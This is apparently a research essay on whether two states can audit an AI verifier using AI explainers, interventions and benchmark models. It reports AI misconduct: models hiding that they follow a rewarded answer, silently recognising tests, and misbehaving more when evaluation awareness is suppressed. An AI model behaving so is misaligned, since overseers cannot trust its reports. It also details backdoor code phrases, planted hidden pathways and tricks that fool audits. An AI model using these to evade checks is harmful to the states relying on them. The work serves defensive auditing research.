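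Barnett illustrates the loop with an island where knights answer questions correctly, knaves answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. A visitor asks an islander whether he is a knight, and he says yes. All knights and knaves would say this, as would half of the fools. If the three groups were equally common, the chance that the islander is a knight would rise from 33% to 40%, but only because some fools would have said no. The answer doesn't help the visitor tell knights from knaves. Likewise, a loop can expose a muddled verifier but not one that deliberately misleads.

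Šekrst and Geld recall the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century machine that supposedly played chess. Its inventor opened it to show audiences the gears, while the chess master inside moved out of sight. The gears were real, and seeing them made the false explanation more convincing. A clean report from inside a tampered verifier could mislead the states in the same way if the tampering also affected what the report showed.

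Natural language autoencoders are nearly circular, because their verbalizers start as copies of the audited model. Šekrst and Geld think that the verbalizers' unverified explanations bring back the problem that researchers built the autoencoders to solve.

Replacing the copy with an unrelated model removes the circularity, but Barnett would say that this alone doesn't fix anything. He argues that circularity is not a special defect, because trusting a questionable source is a mistake on any subject, including its own reliability. This seems right for the states' starting position. If they have no grounds for trusting an explainer, the fact that it is a different model doesn't give them any.

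Still, a loop differs from a chain in practice because its explainer has whatever fault the verifier has. The explainer in a chain may not have that fault, and the states can collect evidence about whether it does.

Auditors could use a third model to check the explainer, but then they would have to check that model too. At some point the checking has to rest on something other than a model's report, such as a measurement or a person's own check. If the models are checked only against one another, the audit has no such basis, however well their reports agree.

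Each state could end its chain with an explainer that its own engineers built. This would give that state the grounds it lacks under premise 4, but the other state would have no reason to accept the result. The verifier might therefore need two audits, one for each state. The audits might not be independent, because both states' engineers would probably train their explainers on much of the same public text.

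### What a clean audit is worth

The difference between a loop and a chain can be put into numbers, though the ones used here are invented. Suppose the states think there is a 20% chance that the verifier is bad, meaning that someone has tampered with it. A sound verifier passes the audit 95% of the time. A bad one passes 10% of the time if the explainer is free of its fault, and 95% of the time if the explainer shares the fault and so overlooks it. Let s be the chance that the explainer shares the fault, if there is one. Then Bayes' rule gives

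P(bad | pass) = 0.2 × (0.10 + 0.85s) / [0.2 × (0.10 + 0.85s) + 0.8 × 0.95].

| How often the explainer shares the fault | Chance that a bad verifier passes | Chance that the verifier is bad after a pass | Chance that the verifier is bad after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 2.6% | 82% |
| One time in ten | 18.5% | 4.6% | 80% |
| Half the time | 52.5% | 12% | 70% |
| Always | 95% | 20% | 20% |

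If the explainer never shares the verifier's fault, a pass reduces the chance that the verifier is bad from 20% to 2.6%. If the explainer always shares it, the chance stays at 20% whatever the result, and the critic is right that the states have learned nothing. Cases in between are only partly circular. Even when the explainer shares the fault half the time, the states learn something from a pass.

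In that half-shared case, improving the explainer helps little. Even if it caught every bad verifier whose fault it doesn't share, the chance of a bad verifier after a pass would fall only from 12.1% to 11.1%. Two passes from the original explainer would bring the figure to 11.2%, and no number of passes would bring it below 11.1%. To get it under 5% with a single pass from the original explainer, the states would have to bring s below about 12%.

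A fail is more reliable than a pass when the explainer may share the verifier's fault. Even if the explainer shares the fault half the time, a fail raises the chance of a bad verifier from 20% to 70%. The states could therefore act on an explainer's warning even if they would largely discount its reassurance. This assumes that nobody wants to discredit a sound verifier, but a state that wanted to leave the agreement might tamper with an explainer so that it raised false alarms.

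Nobody knows the value of s for a real explainer and a real verifier. Experiments have shown that attackers can induce explainers to give false labels, so assuming that s is zero would be unwise.

### Explainers that suggest where to look

Premise 2 fails whenever the explainer's output is tested by other means. Philosophers of science have long separated discovery, how someone arrives at an idea, from justification, the evidence that the idea is true. A chemist who gets an idea from a dream only has to test the idea, without showing that dreams are reliable. When NLA descriptions led Anthropic's researchers to suspect faulty Russian training data, their search of the data would have shown whether they were right even if the descriptions had been made up.

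According to Šekrst and Geld, a test must not rely on the explanation that it tests. Changing the model's internal state and watching its output can meet this requirement, and so can looking up a training record. Asking a second language model whether the explanation sounds plausible wouldn't meet it. It is therefore better to ask whether auditors can test a particular claim than whether they can trust the explainer in general, because an explainer's reliability doesn't determine whether its claims can be tested.

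Auditors can test an explainer's accusations directly. For example, they can check a claim that the verifier treats one state's records differently by swapping the names on the records and seeing whether the verdict changes. But a state that relies on the verifier needs to know that nothing is wrong, and a clean report gives auditors no specific claim to test. If the word "herons" never appears in the explainer's output, auditors have no reason to test whether it affects the verdict.

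Labels are a partial exception, because each one also implies what shouldn't activate the feature, and a single text containing "herons" would refute the false label. But someone has to choose that text, and if the explainer chooses all the tests, the states are again relying on the explainer.

### Thermometers without a trusted thermometer

The history of thermometers shows that people can validate an instrument without already having one they trust, which matters if the critic replies that every test needs a validated instrument. Hasok Chang, a philosopher of science, tells this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, experimenters needed to know the true temperatures, but they could only have measured those with a good thermometer.

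In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way around this circularity when testing thermometers. He assumed only that a thing has one temperature at a time, so good thermometers of the same type must agree. When he varied how he built each type, mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed even when he filled them to different densities. This gave him a reason to prefer air thermometers, though it didn't prove them right, and later physicists could use them to build something better.

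Auditors could copy Regnault by training several verbalizers for the same verifier, each with different starting summaries, and giving them all the same activation. If one describes a university event at Berkeley and another places it in Chicago, the location probably comes from training rather than the activation. This should catch errors that vary between verbalizers, as invented details often do.

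Checking whether several verbalizers agree wouldn't detect an error they all share. Regnault's thermometers could also have agreed and all been wrong, though nobody had tampered with his mercury. If every verbalizer starts as a copy of a tampered verifier, they may agree because they all inherited the tampering. Early thermometer makers could also check their instruments against the fixed points of melting ice and boiling water. The nearest equivalent for verbalizers is a model whose contents researchers already know. However, it is harder to be sure that results on such a model carry over to the verifier than that ice melts at the same temperature in another room.

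### Weaker explainers

A simple explainer may be easier to trust than a capable one. A linear classifier, for instance, is too simple to contain a plan to deceive anyone, but it also misses more than a capable explainer would.

The earlier figures suggest that a simple explainer can be a better choice than a more capable one that shares the verifier's faults. If a simple explainer misses 40% of bad verifiers but never shares their faults, a verifier that passes has a 9.5% chance of being bad. With a capable explainer that shares the fault half the time and misses only 10% of bad verifiers otherwise, that chance is 12.1%. The simple explainer remains the better choice until it misses more than 52.5% of bad verifiers.

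But an independent explainer helps little if it can hardly read the activations, as happened when Li and colleagues used an unrelated model. Narrow tools also test only for what somebody thought to check. So a simple explainer is much more useful when the states know which facts a verdict should depend on than when they are looking for something unexpected.

### Several different models

The states could also use several explainers from different companies and accept the verifier only if all of them clear it. This helps to the extent that the explainers make different mistakes. If two explainers each miss 10% of bad verifiers and their misses are independent, only 1% of bad verifiers (0.10 × 0.10) get past both.

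Now suppose that half of each auditor's misses have a common cause, such as a kind of fault that neither was trained to recognise. The common cause makes both miss 5% of bad verifiers. In the other 95% of cases, each auditor misses with probability x, where 0.05 + 0.95x = 0.10, so x is about 0.053. The chance that k auditors all miss is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053ᵏ.

This is about 5.3% for two auditors and about 5.0% for three. Adding more auditors would not bring it below 5%.

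A second auditor is still worth having. If the states start with 20% suspicion, as before, and the auditors' false alarms are independent, a pass from one auditor that never shares the verifier's fault reduces the suspicion to 2.6%. A pass from both auditors reduces it to 1.4%, but it would fall to 0.3% if they were fully independent. Adding a third auditor to the pair with the common cause leaves it at 1.4%.

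In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models to see how often they fail together. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options and the models choose among the three wrong ones at random, they would give the same answer only a third of the time. Errors were more correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, so it makes sense to choose explainers from different developers and with different architectures. But errors were also substantially more correlated among accurate models, which auditors would most want to use.

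Some of this agreement may have a harmless cause. As *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* points out, the measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the right answer and any good model that errs is more likely to choose them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) used a more detailed measure that also accounts for correct answers and the probabilities that models give to each option. It too found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. It also found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, which is a problem for an audit in which the explainer resembles the verifier.

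Newer work has studied panels of judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. They calculate that the ten provide about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for n equally correlated judges gives nearly the same answer:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.21) = 10 / 2.89 ≈ 3.5.

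With a correlation of 0.21 between judges' errors, even a thousand judges would provide less information than five independent ones. In up to 28% of the comparisons between AI systems, treating the judges as independent made one system look significantly better, but the difference wasn't significant after accounting for shared errors.

Hossain and colleagues also found that the appropriate voting method depends on whether most of the judges share an error or only a small group does. If two of ten explainers share a fault, a majority vote would overrule them. If eight share it, the other two could still prevent a mistake under a rule that stops the process after a single warning. The single-warning rule seems safer for a verifier of security agreements, although it would produce more false alarms.

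Using a different kind of model doesn't necessarily help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with specialised decision models, which also grade work against a set of criteria. The two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when they put more effort into their answers. A second decision model, from another vendor and built on a different base model, had correlated errors on six of the seven sets of ordered ratings. Shared training might be the cause, but the judges might also all have read the criteria too literally, or the human raters might have disagreed among themselves. The data weren't enough to tell which explanation was right.

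Agreement alone can't show how correlated the explainers' errors are, because explainers that agree may all be right or all be wrong. Auditors need cases where they know the answer. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) gives a formula that they could apply to verifiers known to be bad:

error correlation = (share that both auditors catch) − (share that the first catches) × (share that the second catches).

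If each auditor catches 900 of 1,000 bad verifiers and both catch the same 850, the covariance between their results is 0.85 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.04. It would be zero if the auditors were independent. This covariance isn't on the same scale as the 0.21 above. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared errors, and choosing a voting method before applying it to new data.

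All these studies measured ordinary mistakes, and a planted code phrase might behave differently. An attacker could plant the phrase in the verifier alone, so an explainer from another company might share this fault less often than it shares ordinary errors. But an attacker who can put text on the public internet might reach several companies' training data. Trusted examples would reveal a shared planted phrase only if they included a similar attack.

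### The compiler problem

Computer scientists have faced a similar problem with compilers, the programs that translate source code into the machine code that a computer runs. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly added a back door to the program that checks passwords. It also recognised when it was compiling a new version of itself and added the same trick to that version. The attacker could then delete the trick from the compiler's source code, and it would survive in the machine code. People could read every line of source code and find nothing, because the compiler that translated it had been altered.

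The AI verifier is like the password program, and the explainer is like the compiler that everyone relies on when they inspect or rebuild it. David A. Wheeler developed a defence for compilers called diverse double-compiling, which uses a second, unrelated compiler:

1. Use the second compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source code. This produces a new compiler that should do what the source says, although its machine code will look different.
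2. Use the new compiler to translate the same source code again.
3. Compare the result, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler.

If the suspect compiler contains no hidden trick and always gives the same output for the same input, the two files will be identical. If it does contain a trick, they will differ unless the second compiler inserts the same one. The second compiler can therefore be old, slow or even malicious in other ways, as long as it translates this source correctly and doesn't share the trick. This means s has to be low, but nobody needs to prove that the second compiler is trustworthy in general.

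The states could use a second explainer in a similar way, but they couldn't carry out the third step. Two correct compilers must end up with the same bits, while two true explanations of an activation can use entirely different words, and two explanations that differ by one word can have opposite meanings. Reconstruction scores wouldn't show whether the explanations agree, since in Denamganaï's experiment a faithful paraphrase lowered the score more than an altered claim did. Someone would have to judge whether they agree, and if a language model did this, the comparison would depend on another AI judgement.

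Numbers are easier to compare than explanations. Both states can check that the verifier they run is bit-for-bit identical to the one they audited. Each can also calculate the activations on its own computers and check that the results match to within rounding error. For the few properties that have a machine-checked proof, each state could run its own small checking program instead of relying on an explainer.

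The states could try to imitate Wheeler's whole procedure by training the verifier twice from the same data, with every random choice fixed, and comparing the weights. A match would be good evidence that the weights came from that data. But Wheeler's method works because people can then read the compiler's source code. The closest thing a language model has to source code is its training data, which is far too large for people to read, so the states would probably ask a language model to search it.

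## Testing an explanation by changing the model's internal state

If an explanation of one of the AI verifier's internal states is true, changing that state should change the verifier's behavior. Auditors can therefore change the state, let the rest of the computation run, and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

Suppose an explainer has labelled a feature "more chips than the agreement allows". Auditors run the verifier on a record it normally classifies as compliant, but raise this feature to the strength it has on records with too many chips. If the label is right, the verdict should change to a violation. The verdict comes from the verifier's own computation, so the explainer can't influence it.

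### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes the information a component contributes to a task. Researchers measure the model's performance on a set of prompts, replace the component's activation with a value that carries no information about the prompt, and measure again. An explanation fails this test if performance stays about the same when the component is supposed to be essential, or drops when it is supposed to be irrelevant.

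The replacement value can affect the result of the test. Researchers have used zero, the component's average activation, and its activation on another prompt chosen at random. Suppose a component always outputs either 4 or 6, and later layers work properly only with those values. Replacing the output with 0 or with the average, 5, could damage the model even if the choice between 4 and 6 had no bearing on the task. An output from a random prompt avoids this problem because it is always 4 or 6. *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, recommends random prompts for a similar reason.

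Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with two landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but give that component the stored activation.
3. See whether the model now says "Paris" instead of "Rome".

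Let m be the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome", measured as the difference between their logits, the raw scores that the model turns into next-word probabilities. Then

effect = (m_patched − m_Colosseum) / (m_Eiffel − m_Colosseum).

If m is 4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt, −3 on the Colosseum prompt and 2.6 after the patch, the effect is 5.6 / 7 = 0.8. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an effect near 1 indicates that the component is sufficient to carry the information. An effect near 0 is evidence against an explanation that places the information in that component.

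One high score is still weak evidence, because the copied activation may contain several kinds of information. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends combining patching with ablation, testing on new families of prompts, and patching in unrelated states as a control.

Steering adds a vector to an activation instead of replacing it. The vector often comes from a difference, such as the average activation on prompts about France minus the average on prompts about Italy. If h is the activation and Δ is the difference, one version is

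h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. The explanation fails if the output doesn't move in the predicted direction, or if a random vector of the same length moves it just as far.

### From Dallas to Sacramento

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital.

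To form a hypothesis, the researchers trained a replacement model, a more readable imitation of Haiku in which 30 million features stand in for the neurons. They traced which features influenced which others on this prompt, labelled the features by looking at texts that activated them, and grouped similar ones by hand. In the resulting diagram, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". But the diagram showed how the replacement model worked, and Haiku might have worked differently.

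The researchers therefore intervened on Haiku by setting each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal strength. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that prepare the model to say a capital, Haiku gave answers that weren't capitals.

In its best-known test, "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" repeats the analysis with Oakland in place of Dallas to find a set of "California" features. It then returns to the Dallas sentence, suppresses the "Texas" features and activates the "California" ones, and Haiku answers "Sacramento".

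A memorised sentence about Dallas would not explain this answer, because Dallas was still in the prompt. If the new features had only promoted words connected with California, "Los Angeles" would have been at least as natural an answer. The researchers also finalised their labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they couldn't adjust the explanation to fit the results. They think Haiku uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

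### Testing what an explanation leaves out

The Dallas experiments changed the parts of the model that the explanation mentions. An explanation can pass tests like these and still omit much of what the model does. Causal scrubbing is stricter because it also changes everything that the explanation implies is irrelevant.

The explanation first has to specify which inputs each component treats alike. Suppose a small network receives three numbers. According to the explanation, component A checks whether the first number is above 3, component B checks whether the second is above 3, and the output depends only on whether either check succeeds. The third number and component C play no part. On the input (5, 6, 7), auditors should then be able to replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4) without changing the output, because 5 and 8 are both above 3. They should also be able to use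 C's activation from any input.

Causal scrubbing makes all such swaps together. It works backwards from the output, and at each step it picks a random input that should be equivalent if the explanation is true and uses the activation from that input. If L is the model's average error, the score is

share recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model),

where L_model is the error of the unaltered model and L_shuffled is its error when researchers shuffle the correct answers at random. A complete and correct explanation should recover about 100%.

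Redwood Research tried the method on a small network that checks whether brackets are balanced. A claim about which attention heads matter, combined with an account of how some of them work, recovered 88% or 84%, depending on which heads were explained. Combining the accounts of all the heads recovered 72%. A more specific explanation permits more swaps, and in this test a single run could combine activations from up to 51 inputs.

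In another test, the researchers studied how a two-layer language model repeats patterns, such as predicting "Smith" after "Mary" because "Mary Smith" came earlier. A simple version of the accepted explanation recovered only 35%. A version that included several more routes by which information could travel recovered 86%.

Nobody has settled how high a score should be. One of the method's authors later admitted to having wrongly believed they knew what the scores meant, and said that an explanation scoring 50% could be mostly right or basically useless. In another comment, Buck Shlegeris says the results helped persuade the group to stop interpretability research. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and would judge interpretability methods by how well they do on practical tasks. But a commenter who applied causal scrubbing to published explanations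 of a toy network for modular arithmetic found that they held up quite well.

A wrong explanation can also pass. Causal scrubbing can't distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the test data. It can give too high a score to an explanation that omits components that make the right answer less likely, because the swaps disable them. Because the score is an average, an explanation that omits "herons" would lose very little if it appears in one record in a thousand, so auditors should examine the largest individual errors too.

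*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* provides another fixed procedure, which uses statistical tests to check whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. Once auditors have stated an explanation precisely, they can run tests like these without further AI judgement.

### Keeping AI judgement out of the test

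The arithmetic of an intervention doesn't depend on a language model's opinion, but the decisions around it may. The agent built by Haklay and colleagues chose both its hypotheses and its prompts for patching. Such an agent could protect a false explanation by choosing prompts on which it happens to hold. If the model answers in free text, a grader could also count an ambiguous answer as a success. (The score that Haklay and colleagues base on exchanging attention heads avoids a grader.)

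The hypothesis can come from an AI, as long as the auditors write down its prediction before the test. Each state could keep a copy. To stop an agent from choosing convenient tests, the auditors could pick the features at random and draw the records at random from a pool that both states contributed to. They could ask for an output that a program can check by exact match, such as "Sacramento" or a verdict of "compliant".

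A verdict has only two possible values, so one correct prediction is weak evidence for an explanation. Changing the model's internal state with random vectors helps measure how often a prediction would be right by chance. If random vectors flipped the verdict half the time, someone who always predicted a flip would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row. If random vectors almost never flipped it, even a few correctly predicted flips would be good evidence.

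### Editing the description of an activation

Descriptions from an activation verbalizer are harder to test, because they don't identify a feature that auditors can turn up or down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues addressed this with the reconstructor, the half of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) that turns text back into an activation. They edited a description, reconstructed activations from the original and edited versions, and used the difference between the two activations to steer the model.

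The researchers first tried this on a couplet. Claude Opus 4.6 received a first line ending in "grab it" and normally ended the second with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break suggested that the model was already planning this rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then used the edit to steer the model at the line break only. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

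The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. In a more direct test on Opus 4.6, the researchers replaced the whole activation at the line break with the one reconstructed from the edited description, but the model's behaviour didn't change. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier work had located the planning, so the researchers may have used the wrong layer in Opus.

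Even the successes have a simpler explanation, since a vector made from the word "mouse" might just make the model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had been planning. Lindsey and colleagues ran a useful control for this in their work on Haiku 3.5. They steered the model towards a different rhyme at various positions, and the steering worked only at the line break.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment by editing a word that didn't name the answer. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA descriptions and steered the model with the difference at a single token. This made odd answers more common, and steering with a random vector had less effect.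 Every answer was still a number, so a program can check whether it is odd and the test needs no grader.

The researchers take the result as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld suggest that, because the vector carries the content of the edit, the model may have responded as if the prompt had said that even numbers carry a penalty. In that case the state still influences the choice, but it could represent the instructions rather than a belief. The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

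### Measuring awareness of a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLA descriptions to measure whether Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested without saying so. No ground truth is available for this awareness, so they changed conditions that should affect it and checked whether the measure changed too.

For each transcript, a grader judged whether the NLA descriptions at 50 random tokens from Opus 4.6's responses each showed awareness of a test. The whole transcript counted as showing awareness if at least one description did.

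| What the researchers varied | What happened to measured awareness | Work done by language models, besides describing and grading |
|---|---|---|
| Test transcripts or real use | Above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and 4% on ordinary coding sessions | None |
| Steering towards or away from "this is a test" | Rose or fell as predicted on all six evaluations | None |
| More realistic prompts | Stayed the same or fell on all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within the noise | Claude rewrote the prompts and judged their realism |

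In seven of the ten evaluations above 5%, the model never mentioned being tested. An auditor who read only its answers would have missed whatever the NLA detected.

However, the 4% floor comes from two transcripts out of 50, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation with a rate slightly above 5% is hard to distinguish from the floor. Small grading errors are also magnified because a transcript counts as positive if any one of its 50 descriptions does. If false positives are independent, a grader that wrongly flags only 0.08% of descriptions will flag about 4% of transcripts, since 1 − 0.9992⁵⁰ is about 0.04. Doubling that error rate would give nearly 8%. Benchmark questions might well cause such errors, because the grader has to distinguish a description of a test from a description of text that merely looks like an exam.

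The steering result also doesn't show that the model's own assessment changed. The researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads, so the verbalizer may have mentioned tests because it was reading the added vector.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. They object to calling it a belief, because a state that encoded artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would change in the same way. Donnelly and colleagues' section sign had a similar problem, since it appeared mostly on questions that looked like exams. Auditors could check whether a state tracks testing or just the style of the prompt by giving the model a real user's question in exam format and a test written like an ordinary request.

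For some purposes, an auditor could leave the question of belief open. The agreement depends on whether the verifier's verdicts change when auditors suppress the state. Anthropic ran this kind of test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model misbehaved more when the signal associated with being evaluated was removed.

### Right answers by the wrong route

An intervention can produce exactly the predicted answer and still support a false explanation. Makelov and colleagues showed how this happens when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole activation. If v is the direction, with length 1, and p_A and p_B are the strengths of v in two prompts' activations, the patched activation is

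act_B + (p_A − p_B)v.

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output. The second could change the output but is 0 on both prompts, so the model doesn't use it for this task. Let the activations be A = (1, 0) and B = (−1, 0), and patch along the diagonal v = (0.71, 0.71). Then p_A is 0.71, p_B is −0.71, and the patched activation is (0, 1). The patch has changed the second number from 0 to 1, so the output changes as predicted, and the researchers wrongly conclude that the model stores the information along v.

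This danger is greatest when researchers let an optimiser search for the direction that best produces the expected answer, as in distributed alignment search. Makelov and colleagues used this method on the Mary-and-John task and found a direction that seemed to encode the positions of the names, but it was in a feed-forward layer that contributes almost nothing to the circuit. They also found a direction elsewhere that passed further tests, so the search doesn't always mislead. They argue that many feed-forward layers are likely to contain false directions, while Wu and colleagues have disputed how often the problem arises in practice.

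Intervening on whole activations can also give misleading results. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), Grant and colleagues found that many kinds of intervention often push activations outside the range that the model normally produces. In artificial examples, these shifts activated hidden pathways while the output still agreed with the hypothesis.

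Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how well researchers can detect such cases by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so they didn't change the models' answers there. Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off to see exactly which interventions had depended on them. They ran 1,405,500 interventions on two tasks, in which the models chose between "is" and "are" or between "he" and "she".

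Optimised searches found the hidden pathways very easily. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, a planted pathway accounted for most of the decision in 81–100% of the cases where distributed alignment search succeeded.

One safeguard is to look for patched activations that lie far from normal ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags them by their Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much activations usually vary in each direction. Liu and Chen found this measure inconsistent at spotting successes that came through a planted pathway, with an AUROC of 0.82 in one setting and 0.32, worse than guessing, in another.

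Their own test examines what happens after the intervention. It forces later neurons back into the range they have in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference disappears:

HPC = max(0, sign(LD) × (LD − LD_clamped)) / median|LD|.

LD is the logit difference after the intervention, LD_clamped is the same difference with the later neurons held in range, and the median comes from ordinary prompts. A high value suggests that the answer depended on unusual activity. The test worked well when individual neurons left their normal range, with an AUROC of 0.82–1.00. When a pathway used only an unusual combination of normal values, the AUROC fell to 0.39–0.70 on the three larger models. A refined version reversed part of this drop, but not on every task.

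In models without planted pathways, the problem looked rare. At most 0.8% of the successful interventions in GPT-2 and Pythia depended on neurons taking values outside their normal range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where the share was about 30% on the "is" or "are" task in one kind of search. Liu and Chen had barred that search from using the genuine signal, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary practice. The check could have missed unusual combinations of values that were each normal.

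These results are fairly reassuring for research on untampered models. But a state could plant such a pathway in the AI verifier to mislead the auditors, and testing the verifier on ordinary records wouldn't reveal it. Auditors can reduce the risk by intervening on features they chose beforehand, instead of searching for whichever direction gives the expected verdict.

### Backup components and untried inputs

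An intervention can also have no effect even when the component matters. Some components are inactive until another one stops working, then take over its job, as the backup name movers can in the Mary-and-John circuit. If the verifier had a backup like this, auditors could ablate the component that makes the verifier favour one state, see the same verdict, and wrongly conclude that the component wasn't responsible. To avoid this, they would have to disable the component and its backup together.

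The Dallas experiments also depend on the replacement model. Lindsey and colleagues changed the replacement's features, and for technical reasons some of the effects they measured inside Haiku had to agree with the diagram, so they give most weight to Haiku's final answers. Šekrst and Geld agree that reading the result from the original model's output keeps the test partly independent, since a bad imitation would tend to predict effects that don't appear. But the replacement may have no feature for a planted code phrase, in which case researchers can't run this test on the phrase.

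Each diagram also took a lot of human effort, and Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the successes they describe are a selected sample. Patching takes a lot of computation, because testing every component on one prompt requires a separate run of the model for each component. Researchers can estimate all the effects at once with a faster approximation and then check the largest ones exactly, though the approximation may miss some effects.

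If the verifier has a million features and the auditors can make 100 runs a second, changing every feature once takes just under three hours per record. This could find some planted faults even if the auditors don't know the code phrase. For example, if the phrase normally activates a feature that alone makes the verifier report compliance, activating that feature directly on a record with an obvious violation would change the verdict to compliant.

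This search would miss the feature that fires on both "herons" and repeated names. Repeated names don't make the verifier report compliance, so the code phrase must work through this feature in combination with at least one other. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, and the auditors would need about 158 years to test them all on one record at the same speed. They would have to choose which pairs to test, and if they relied on an explainer for that choice, its explanations could lead them to skip the pair that matters.

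## Testing the explainer on models whose contents are known

Auditors who can't test every pair of features have to let an explainer suggest which ones to try, so they need to know how often it is right. They can measure this by testing it on models whose contents they already know, much as a laboratory checks a scale with standard weights. The testers fix the right answers beforehand, so the explainer's score doesn't depend on its own reports. A good score would give the two states a reason to trust the explainer without relying on an AI model's unchecked claims. The critic says they lack such a reason.

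These tests are limited because the models people know best are the least like an AI verifier. Testers can know everything about a ten-line program, but in a large language model they may know only the one fault they planted.

### Functions with known rules

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides over 2,000 small functions for testing explainers. The explainer can run a function on any input but can't read its code. Some functions do arithmetic or rearrange letters. Others imitate parts of a language model, such as a neuron that responds to words about road transport. Some have a deliberate exception, like one that gives a country's capital but returns "undefined" for countries in South America. A verifier with a planted code phrase would be similar, since it would work normally except on a small set of inputs that nobody had told the auditors about.

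For arithmetic functions, the explainer writes its own code g to imitate the function f, and a program computes

error = E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²]

for inputs from −128 to 128. An error below 0.1 counts as a success, and no language model takes part in the scoring. For descriptions in words, another language model reads the description and picks which of three examples fits it, so guessing succeeds a third of the time.

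GPT-4, the best agent tested, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. On the functions that rearrange letters, its code was right 23% of the time, while its descriptions in words scored 82%. Much of that gap probably comes from the scoring, because a vague description can be enough to pick one example out of three.

GPT-4 is several generations old and current models would probably do better, but its failures are still a warning. It usually got a function's general behaviour right but missed the exceptions. For example, the road transport function gave "bus" 0.98 and "train" only 0.13, but GPT-4 concluded that the function responded to ground transport. GPT-4 also tended to start by testing everyday words like "apple" and "dog", which don't help identify a function for arachnids. When the researchers gave it ten initial words, two of them relevant, its success on such concepts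 rose from 56% to 89%. Auditors trying to discover a concept like "herons" couldn't give it this help, because they wouldn't know which words were relevant.

The answers also depend partly on AI judgement, because the imitation neurons are a language model, Vicuna, following instructions. The researchers checked Vicuna with words that people had matched to each concept. Those words scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.08 for unrelated words.

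### Programs turned into model weights

FIND tests only what an explainer can learn from inputs and outputs. To test an explainer that reads activations, researchers need a network whose internal workings they already know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) produces such networks by compiling a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

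One of their programs computes what share of the tokens so far are "x". For the text "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled model, a feed-forward layer writes 1 into one position of the activation if the token is "x" and 0 otherwise. An attention head then averages these numbers over the tokens so far and writes the result into another position. The activation has 14 numbers, and the other 12 encode the input. The model also has two layers that do nothing and are there only because the design requires them, so any purpose an explainer finds for them is made up.

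Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) collected 121 of these programs, with their compiled weights, in *TracrBench*. They asked GPT-4-turbo to write programs for 101 tasks, but it got only 57 right, so they wrote the rest by hand and checked them all. Using a language model to write programs does little harm here, because the compiler determines what the weights do.

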